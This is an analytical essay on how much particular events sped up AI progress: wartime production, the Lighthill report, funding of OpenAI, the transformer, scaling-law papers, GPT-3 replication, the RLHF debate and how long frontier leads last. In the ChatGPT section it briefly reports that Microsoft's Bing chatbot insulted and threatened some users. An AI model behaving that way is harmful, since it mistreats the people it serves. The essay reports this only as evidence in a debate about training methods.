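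This lasting gain looks more like a change in slope than a jump. It was concentrated in counties that already patented heavily in the same technologies, so the money strengthened existing centers rather than creating new ones. It is less clear how much of the later growth came from the wartime contracts, because the Cold War brought more military research money, often to the same places, and Britain and France had suffered far more war damage than the United States. Gross and Sampat caution against generalizing from the war in a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*.

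The war also helps with a question that comes up for every exponential trend, which is whether effort causes progress or merely grows alongside it. The cost of making a product usually falls as manufacturers gain experience, measured by the total number they have made so far. But costs may also fall over time for other reasons. Writing c for unit cost and Z for experience, a simple model is

log c = constant + αt + β log Z.

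If production grows exponentially at rate g, then total production does so too, and log Z rises in a straight line with slope g. The equation becomes

log c = constant + (α + βg)t,

and the data reveal only the sum α + βg. An economist could attribute the whole fall in cost to experience, or none of it, and fit the data equally well.

American weapons production broke this pattern because it rose steeply and then fell, for military reasons that had little to do with cost. Ford's output of one armored car model peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor hours per car kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used three sets of wartime data to separate the effect of production experience from a general time trend. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labor per unit, 60%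 of the fall in unit costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices, and experience accounted for most of the rest. They estimated that doubling total production cut labor per unit by about 14% but unit costs by only about 4%.

Wartime demand therefore produced a gain that outlasted the peak in production, but roughly half the progress would have happened anyway. The effect varied a lot between products, and the data cannot show whether the gains from experience came from practice on the factory floor or from research that grew with production. AI has the same statistical problem as peacetime manufacturing. Training compute, research staff and spending have all grown roughly exponentially for years, so a regression of capability on any one of them partly picks up the effects of the others. Separating out the effect of compute would take a lab or country whose compute stalled while the other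 inputs kept growing, which is one reason export controls interest economists.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

The most famous funding shock in AI happened in Britain. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill completed a review of AI for the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science there. The published report, Lighthill (1973), approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but harshly criticized the attempt to connect the two through general-purpose robots. Histories of AI often name the report as a major cause of an "AI winter" in the 1970s.

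Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent review before it began. The report was therefore not an outside shock like a sudden death. If officials already had doubts about AI, they might have cut its funding without Lighthill, though perhaps later and with more opposition.

Edinburgh, one of the two main British centers, was also in trouble before the report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that Richard Gregory, a leader of Edinburgh's AI department, left in 1970. Lighthill, hardly a neutral judge, later claimed that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish because it allowed the university to move the combative Donald Michie aside. In 1982 two reviewers recommended a significant upgrade to Edinburgh's staff and facilities, although one of them, Roger Needham, had broadly agreed with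 Lighthill in 1973. Their recommendation suggests that Edinburgh was short of resources, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage was due to the report.

There is little sign that AI research declined worldwide in the 1970s. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field grew steadily through the decade. He reports that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year. According to TWiT, Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost funding in this period. Membership measures interest rather than results, so the growth doesn't rule out that AI would have progressed faster with more funding.

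Nobody seems to have made a proper difference-in-differences estimate for Britain. It would be difficult because the American labs, the natural comparison, had cuts of their own, and some British researchers moved to the United States. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, had trouble finding funding in Britain afterward and moved to California in 1978. The formula would count his later work on backpropagation twice, as a loss to Britain and a gain to the United States, as with the researchers who left country A. The report probably did set British AI back for some years. The claim that it slowed AI as a whole is only an assertion, and the membership figures are mild evidence against it.

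### The Fifth Generation and the American response

Japan tried the opposite policy. In 1982 its trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build parallel computers that would reason by formal logic. The ministry spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. The project built working machines and trained many researchers, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that there was little demand for specialized ones. Today's language models are based on neural networks, which were not the project's focus, so it probably contributed little directly to current trends.

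The largest effect of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project may have been on Japan's rivals. In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Britain started the £350 million Alvey program the same year. American and British officials openly cited Japan when they argued for the money, which is good evidence that the Japanese project influenced these decisions. The size of its influence is less certain, because DARPA managers had already wanted a bigger computing program and the Japanese threat made it easier to persuade Congress to fund one.

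The response also makes comparing Japan with the United States an unreliable way to measure the project's effect. If the project raised research spending in both countries, the comparison could show no effect even though both had changed. The same would happen if one AI lab's bold investment frightened the others into matching it.

It is harder to say what the extra American money achieved. Strategic Computing helped pay for research on speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer one of the vehicles. Even if modern AI descends partly from this work, that doesn't show when others would have done similar work without DARPA.

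### Two payments to OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Some critics think the grant helped start the AI race that the foundation feared. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that spent about $30 million a year, so the grant equaled about a third of its annual spending. The full grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says it raised in donations.

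The size of the grant does not tell us its effect, because other donors might have given more. Suppose that none had, and that OpenAI had made do with a third less compute while still increasing it 4.5-fold a year. It would have reached each level of compute later by

log 1.5 / log 4.5 = 0.27 years,

or a little over three months. This delay applies to one lab, and the world frontier might have moved less. On the other hand, the calculation treats a research lab as a machine for using chips. If the money had kept a crucial team together, the effect could have been larger, but there is no public evidence either way.

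Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year and later voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The grant may therefore have influenced OpenAI more through its board than through its budget, though this too is a guess, since it depends on what other directors would have done.

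Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. A few months earlier, OpenAI had said it would need billions of dollars for computing and had created a for-profit arm to raise the money. It then trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. These facts show that the money was useful and that OpenAI thought it needed a large investor, but not that the investor had to be Microsoft. Google and Amazon also had enough computers, but nobody outside the negotiations knows what terms OpenAI could have got from them or how long a deal would have taken.

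In June 2019, before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the company's leaders in an email that it was several years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. The email became public in 2024 through an antitrust case against Google. It is limited evidence that Microsoft would have spent heavily on AI in any case, perhaps through another lab or its own researchers, and that Google already had the means to train very large models. It does not show whether anyone else would have used such resources to scale up a language model as early as OpenAI did.

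Neither payment resembles an NIH windfall. Microsoft invested after seeing what OpenAI had done with GPT-2, so OpenAI's later success partly reflects Microsoft's judgment in choosing it. An economist would want to compare OpenAI with an equally promising lab that just missed getting the money, but there doesn't seem to have been one.

### Why the methods strain on frontier AI

The study of subfields covered 452 scientists' deaths and more than 34,000 subfields, while frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading labs. If an analyst builds a synthetic control for OpenAI from four rivals and repeats the test on each rival, the real event can at best produce the largest of five gaps, which would happen one time in five by chance. More frequent data would not help much, because the labs rarely set new records and each has only one history.

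Comparisons between labs also miss any effect that is the same for every lab. If a paper raises every lab's best score by five points in the same month, the constant for that month in the event-study equation absorbs the entire gain, and the estimated effect is zero.

Partial spillovers make it just as hard to compare labs. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, shows that when the First World War cut off scientific exchange, scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research became less productive relative to those who had relied on research from home. AI labs depend on one another in a similar way, so a lab that appears untouched by a rival's setback may also have lost a source of ideas. Comparing the two labs understates the setback's effect if both slow down, and overstates it if the rival's staff move to the comparison lab.

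AI companies also see many events coming. Buyers can stockpile chips before an expected restriction, and a lab that is confident of closing an investment can start hiring before it signs. Azoulay's team could discard more than half of the deaths in its sample because colleagues might have expected them, and still had 112 left. Researchers who study frontier labs have too few events to exclude the expected ones.

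These methods should work better below the frontier, where there are more researchers and more chance events. For instance, a government that gives academics free computing time could rank the applications and publish the scores near the cutoff. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would show what extra compute does for university research, though perhaps not what it does at the frontier.

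Fogel's approach works better for a single world trend, because it needs an alternative scenario rather than a comparison group. It is least speculative when the event is a new technique. Researchers can still train an older kind of network on the same data as a transformer and measure how much more compute it needs to perform equally well. They cannot run a similar test of what would have happened without Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019.

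## How much key papers contributed

Training an old design and a new one side by side gives the new one's compute-equivalent gain. For language models, researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. At a given loss L,

gain = (compute the old design needs to reach L) / (compute the new design needs to reach L).

If the old design needs 10^21 operations to reach a loss of 3.0 and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^20, the new design gives a fourfold gain in compute efficiency. That equals six and a half months of progress if effective compute grows thirteenfold a year.

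The gain may be different at a lower loss. If the old design needs 10^23 operations to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs only 5 × 10^21, the gain is 20. A gain that changes with the amount of compute is called scale-dependent. In the extreme case, the old design stops improving before it reaches the target, and the gain has no finite value. The measured gain therefore depends on the target. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that choosing an easy or a hard target could change the measured pace of progress about tenfold.

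### The transformer's share of nine years

The usual starting point for language models is a statistical estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected the results of 231 models on standard bodies of text and fitted them to

L = A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the date. The exponential terms represent better methods, which make a recent model perform as if it were larger and had read more. The fitted rates are the source of the eight-month halving time for compute. Over the years 2014 to 2023 that comes to a gain of about 22,000, which later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. It is an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000.

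Ho and colleagues then let transformers have a lower loss than other networks of the same size, data and date. The difference was 4.6%, and an older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to make it up. Gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the total has to be worked out in logarithms:

log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 0.20, and 0.20 × 9 years ≈ 1.8 years.

This is the source of the claim that the transformer accounted for a fifth of the progress, or nearly two years of it. The 95% interval on the factor runs from 3.3 to 45.7, which the same calculation converts to between one and three and a half years. The final version of the paper raised the central estimate to 9.6. These figures count only progress in methods. Labs were also increasing their compute, and at today's rate of growth in effective compute, a factor of 7 equals only about nine months of progress.

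Some papers give the transformer's factor as 60 and attribute that to Ho and colleagues too. They do mention such a number, but it comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, who compared the transformer with Seq2Seq, a translation program from 2014. Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train. The transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 and reached Seq2Seq's level a fifth of the way through, so the gain was

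4.0 × 10^19 / (0.2 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61.

The factor of 60 includes three years of other people's improvements. Hernandez and Brown found a ninefold gain over Google's translation system of 2016, the year before the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, reports beating the best earlier single models at English-to-French translation with less than a quarter of the previous record-holder's training compute. A factor between 4 and 10 is therefore a much more reasonable estimate for this one paper than 60.

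Operation counts don't capture how well the transformer suits graphics chips. It processes all the words of a training text at once, while older networks read them one after another. Google Research's *Transformer*, the blog post that announced the design, reported that this made training up to ten times faster.

### A possible bias in the 22,000

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ between labs, and that a lab decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work. If labs with better methods use less data, the regression is fitted to good results from small datasets. It then underestimates how much additional data helps and attributes the improvement to the passage of time instead.

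Experiments that hold the method fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it might be nine times too high. If so, the total would fall from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since the labs with the best methods may have the most data. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the regression estimated 93% when good methods were paired with small datasets and 16.5% when they were paired with large ones. A total gain of 3x is hard to believe, because controlled experiments find a larger gain from the transformer alone. However, the correction might not change the transformer's share much. If β is larger, the same 4.6% improvement in loss is equivalent to a smaller increase in compute,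 so the transformer's gain shrinks along with the total.

### Taking the pieces out one at a time

An experimenter can avoid this bias by controlling how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

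| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the numbers inside a layer | After the layer's main step | Before it | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Way of marking word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Several | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

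Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, which reads text in order and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the transformer should need 21.7 times less compute, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. The discrepancy was about as large for changes made to the transformer since 2017, with a predicted gain of 3.55 times and a measured gain of 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best in the designs they were developed with. They also found that papers proposing a new component tend to report larger gains for it than later comparisons do. Multiplying the gains claimed in a decade of papers will therefore greatly overestimate the total gain.

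A factor of 8 is also far short of 22,000. To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. At a loss of 4.4 the gap had grown to 26-fold. The revised version of the paper fits the results with

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067), and transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. A transformer with the components of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later changes add little at any size.

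The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how labs divided their compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in a paper known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper imply approximately these gains:

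| Training compute | LSTM to modern transformer | Part due to the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 550 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3,300 | 3.4 |
| 2 × 10^23 | 10,000 | 9 |

The paper's first version estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023 and attributed 89% of it, measured on a log scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold and the share to 88%. On this account, those two changes produced nearly all of the gain, and the apparently steady flow of new methods was mostly the same two changes yielding larger gains as labs spent more.

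### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17 operations, so almost everything in that table is extrapolated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to extrapolating about five orders of magnitude from a single study. Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the total over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues checked this by changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to the measured result at 10^16.

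The LSTM also had only a single layer, and its settings came from work on much smaller datasets. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The comparison may also understate the gap, because the models read only 128 word pieces at a time and transformers are probably at their best on longer texts.

Translation results offer a rough check on the fitted curves. The large transformer of 2017 overtook Google's earlier system after about 1.6 × 10^19 operations. At that scale the curves imply a more than 200-fold advantage over a plain LSTM, but Hernandez and Brown found a 9-fold advantage over Google's system. The two figures come from different tasks and need not match, but Google's system was also a deep LSTM with attention, which lets a network draw on whichever earlier words are relevant. Much of the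 transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM may therefore come from attention, which other researchers had introduced in 2014.

The 88% figure may also overstate how much the two big changes contributed. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, Gundlach and colleagues used a twofold gain from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites newer studies that found a 7-fold or 20-fold gain that grows with scale. The experiments also left out improvements in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested every combination of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Data may matter less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm.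 Still, much of the progress in data came from years of filtering web pages, and no single famous paper accounts for it.

Newer statistical estimates do not settle the question. The error bars on those Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few models of different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale.

### How late would the transformer have been?

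All these factors compare the transformer with what came before it. The paper's counterfactual effect depends on what would have come instead, and when. Suppose the transformer is worth a factor f over the older design, and that without the paper a substitute worth h would have arrived d years later. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, the frontier is behind by

log f / log 13 years until the substitute arrives, and log (f/h) / log 13 years afterward.

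Without a contribution of f = 9, the frontier is at first ten months behind. A substitute worth a factor of 6 then shrinks the gap to about two months. Losing a contribution of any size leaves no lasting gap if somebody else soon finds something equally good.

By 2017 several groups were close to inventing the transformer. Attention was already standard in machine translation. In 2016 Google researchers, including Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-authored the transformer paper, built a small model that used attention without recurrence to compare sentences. Five weeks before the transformer paper, Facebook released a translation system that kept attention but replaced recurrence with convolutions, and it beat Google's recurrent system. By Wentworth's test, the field seems to have been about to discover the transformer anyway.

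Recurrent networks had not reached their limit either. In 2018 another team at Google applied the transformer's training techniques to one, and it beat the original transformer on both translation tests in "Attention Is All You Need". Earlier that year the Allen Institute for AI had set records on several language tasks with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so training first on general text did not depend on the transformer. Noam Shazeer, another co-author, compared recurrent networks to steam engines. NVIDIA reported him as saying that the industrial revolution could have run on steam alone, but it "would just have been a pain".

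There are reasons to expect a longer wait. According to *You could have invented Transformers*, the design came out of a huge amount of trial and error, and a rival might have had most of the parts for some time without the right combination. State-space models, the best-known later alternative, matched transformers of moderate size only around 2023. That is weak evidence of a six-year delay, because researchers who already had transformers had little reason to hurry to replace them. State-space models also may not be very different from transformers, since *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes a 2024 proof that they and attention are two views of the same computation.

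Forethought also argues that if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, it becomes harder to miss every year. At 10^15 operations, where the advantage is only about sixfold, a careless version might lose to a well-tuned LSTM, but by 2026 even a badly built transformer would win by a factor of perhaps 100. This argument relies on the same long extrapolation and assumes that labs would have kept spending more on LSTMs, but it still makes a very long delay in discovering the transformer unlikely.

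Without the transformer paper, a fair guess is that something comparable would have appeared one to two years later. The effect on today's frontier is probably smaller, perhaps a few months, because labs would have closed most of the gap once they adopted the substitute. The effect would be larger if the transformer-based models of 2018 and 2019 had also come later and delayed the decision to spend heavily on scale.

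### The scaling-law papers

A scaling law predicts how a model's loss falls as its size, data or compute grows. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They also found that switching between two recurrent designs, or between two training rules, hardly changed the exponent. In 2019 a group at MIT fitted a formula to model size and data together. Kaplan and colleagues followed in January 2020 with laws for size, data and compute across a much wider range.

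Three groups found the same regularity in little more than two years, so its discovery didn't depend on any one of them. Without Kaplan's paper, researchers would probably have had an equivalent within a year. But Baidu's earlier result had attracted much less attention, and Kaplan's paper may have mattered mainly as an argument for larger budgets inside OpenAI.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave the wrong advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. Later work traced the error to small test models, a miscount of parameters and an unsuitable training schedule. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion word pieces. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion, and it outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much compute.

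Part of Chinchilla's contribution was therefore to undo the damage done by Kaplan's paper. If neither paper had appeared, labs might have divided their compute by trial and error, with better or worse results than Kaplan's rule gave. The factor of 9 in the table measures only the difference between the two rules. Ho and colleagues calculated a smaller gain, a factor of 2 to 4, for the largest models of the time. On the thirteenfold trend, a factor of 2 equals three months of progress and a factor of 9 equals about ten months.

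Without Chinchilla, the mistake would probably have lasted about a year longer. Finding it took a few hundred training runs with different mixes of model size and data, which any large lab could afford, and the penalty grew as models got larger. Labs also had a commercial reason to train smaller models on more text, since smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says that frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends, largely for this reason. The delay would probably have had little lasting effect, because a lab can apply the better rule in full to its next model.

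Each of these estimates is for removing one paper. Removing a lab can mean losing more than one, since Google and its subsidiary DeepMind produced both the transformer and Chinchilla papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta developed a large fraction of the innovations behind language models.

### Who spends the compute

If gains depend on scale, a paper's effect keeps changing after publication. In the table above, the advantage over the LSTM grows from 90 to 10,000, mostly because someone trains larger models. Forethought works out how much of the reconstructed progress this explains, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With compute rising as it did, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400. With compute held at 10^18 operations it would have been 155. Since

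log 155 / log 21,400 ≈ 0.51,

about half of the logarithmic gain that people attribute to better methods needed larger budgets as well. Like the two founders, the inventors and the spenders needed each other.

It also becomes unclear what a trend in efficiency measures, because the trend could continue for years after researchers had stopped inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with no new ideas after the first model. Efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

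Forethought concludes that capping the size of training runs would hold back progress in methods more than people had assumed, while suppressing research would achieve less as long as compute kept growing. Epoch AI points out a limit to this argument, which is that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

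Labs with more compute gain more from the same public paper. On the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is 550-fold for a group using 10^20 operations and 10,000-fold for one using 2 × 10^23. Google published the transformer, but in 2020 OpenAI used the most compute to train one, GPT-3.

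## Single labs: the bet on scale and the length of a lead

OpenAI bet on scale with GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier carried out for Rethink Priorities in 2022, puts the computing cost of the final training run at about $12 million. The whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost perhaps $49 million. Google, Microsoft and Facebook could all have afforded that. If one of them was about to make the same decision, OpenAI's bet changed little beyond which company got there first.

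### How soon others matched GPT-3

Cottier studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and looked more briefly at several others. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The table lists six of the models that followed.

| Developer | Model | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Gopher | December 2020 (trained) | 7 | Better |
| Naver | HyperClova | May 2021 (announced) | 12 | Perhaps as good, in Korean |
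| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | June 2021 (trained) | 12 | Similar |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX-20B | January 2022 (trained) | 20 | Worse |
| Google | PaLM | April 2022 (published) | 22 | Much better |
| Meta | OPT-175B | May 2022 (published) | 23 | Slightly worse |

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing its parameters, so each of these groups had to train its own model. The main obstacle for most of them was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train such large models. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, borrowed chips from a cloud company and managed about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Training was also getting cheaper. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of OpenAI's, mostly because newer chips did several times as much work per dollar. Some of the later models might therefore have appeared around the same time even if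 GPT-3 had not existed.

Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers, but were not convinced that much larger language models would be so useful. Google's use of compute supports this. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot on which it had used about a third as much compute as OpenAI used on GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

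DeepMind was closer. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, said that his colleagues began scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind did not get the whole idea from GPT-3, although it may have got some of it from OpenAI by hiring Irving.

Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought rival projects at both DeepMind and Google forward by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether this was due to the paper, the excitement that followed it or inside information. If six months is right, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3, 13 months after GPT-3's publication.

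He also estimated when people in the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. The trend in average training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. But the most expensive models usually run well ahead of the average, and allowing for that gave July 2020, only two months after it. A researcher at another lab suggested about a year. Cottier took a weighted average:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

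The result depends heavily on the weights, because the three inputs range from 2 to 25 months. The calculation in which GPT-3 was almost on schedule gets half the weight.

Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have either built a model as capable as GPT-3 or found the scaling laws behind it within about six months, again with an interval from 1 to 18. This is hard to reconcile with the 13 months for Gopher unless that group would have found the laws well before it built the model. Taken together, the estimates suggest that a model like GPT-3 would have come six months to a year later without OpenAI, though a delay of two months or two years would not be surprising. The estimates are one careful researcher's judgments, informed by about 30 experts, rather than measurements.

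Cottier has since changed his mind about one of the dates. He had counted Meta's OPT-175B as the first successful replication because its scores were within 2% of GPT-3's on average. Readers pointed out that people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse, and Cottier replied that he would probably no longer call it a success. GPT-3 was therefore harder to reproduce outside the richest labs than the 23 months in the table suggest. This matters less for the frontier, since Gopher and PaLM had already passed GPT-3 by the time OPT-175B came out.

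### ChatGPT and the dispute over human feedback

ChatGPT barely advanced the frontier of AI when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. It was a version of GPT-3.5, and developers could already pay to use similar models. But it was free and easy to use, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. If ChatGPT sped up AI progress, it did so mainly by attracting money and competitors.

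OpenAI had trained it partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from a language model, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. In supervised training, a simpler alternative, the language model learns to imitate good answers that people have written.

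Paul Christiano worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, hoping to make AI safer. Some others in AI safety thought this work had mostly made AI more profitable and so hastened the dangers. Christiano disagreed in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

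Christiano argued that imitation worked nearly as well as human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also thought that holding back would have delayed progress less than it seemed, because companies that spend less on AI now have more room to increase spending quickly later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, but the public had not noticed until OpenAI put it in a convenient chat window. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

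Christiano and Habryka disagreed partly about whether ChatGPT needed human feedback at all. Christiano cited comparisons between two versions of GPT-3.5, one with supervised training and one with human feedback, that showed a real but modest difference. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had used only supervised training. If so, supervised training alone was not good enough for a product, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and poor training examples could also explain its behavior.

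The other issue was whether others would have done the same work without OpenAI. Habryka said that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own system for human feedback, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. But DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, which counts in Christiano's favor. But one of Sparrow's senior authors was Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger team on human feedback for language models. Other companies could have been the first to release such a chatbot, though it is less clear who would have replaced the small group that developed the method at OpenAI.

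On the money, the two came closer to agreement. Christiano first objected that if every event as prominent as ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, the total will be far larger than the amount that was ever in doubt. He then noticed that this isn't necessarily a contradiction. If 100 independent events each push investment up or down by $10 billion, their effects partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

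√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion.

Habryka also explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2 to 5%.

They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT sped up powerful AI. Christiano guessed that without it, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. If the same delays applied to today's frontier, which rises about 14 points a year on the ECI, they would equal about 0.3 to 1 point and 2 to 4 points, respectively. Both effects would be too small to distinguish from the normal scatter around the trendline, so we can't tell from the chart who was right.

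### What the length of a lead measures

It is easier to measure how long a lab led than to estimate what would have happened without it. In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each leading model had stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next longest lead was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1. The seventeen models that had led since GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* suggests that Epoch's data shows both how exceptional GPT-4 was and how much competition has intensified.

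Seven weeks is how long a model leads, and a lab can lead for much longer by beating its own record. In the July data, joining successive models from the same developer gives these as the longest runs:

| Lab | Leading models | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June to 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 to 25 March 2025 | 194 |
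| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April to 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 to at least 9 June 2026 | At least 180 |

Part of the apparent drop from a year to seven weeks therefore comes from labs releasing models more often, but OpenAI's three later runs were still much shorter than GPT-4's.

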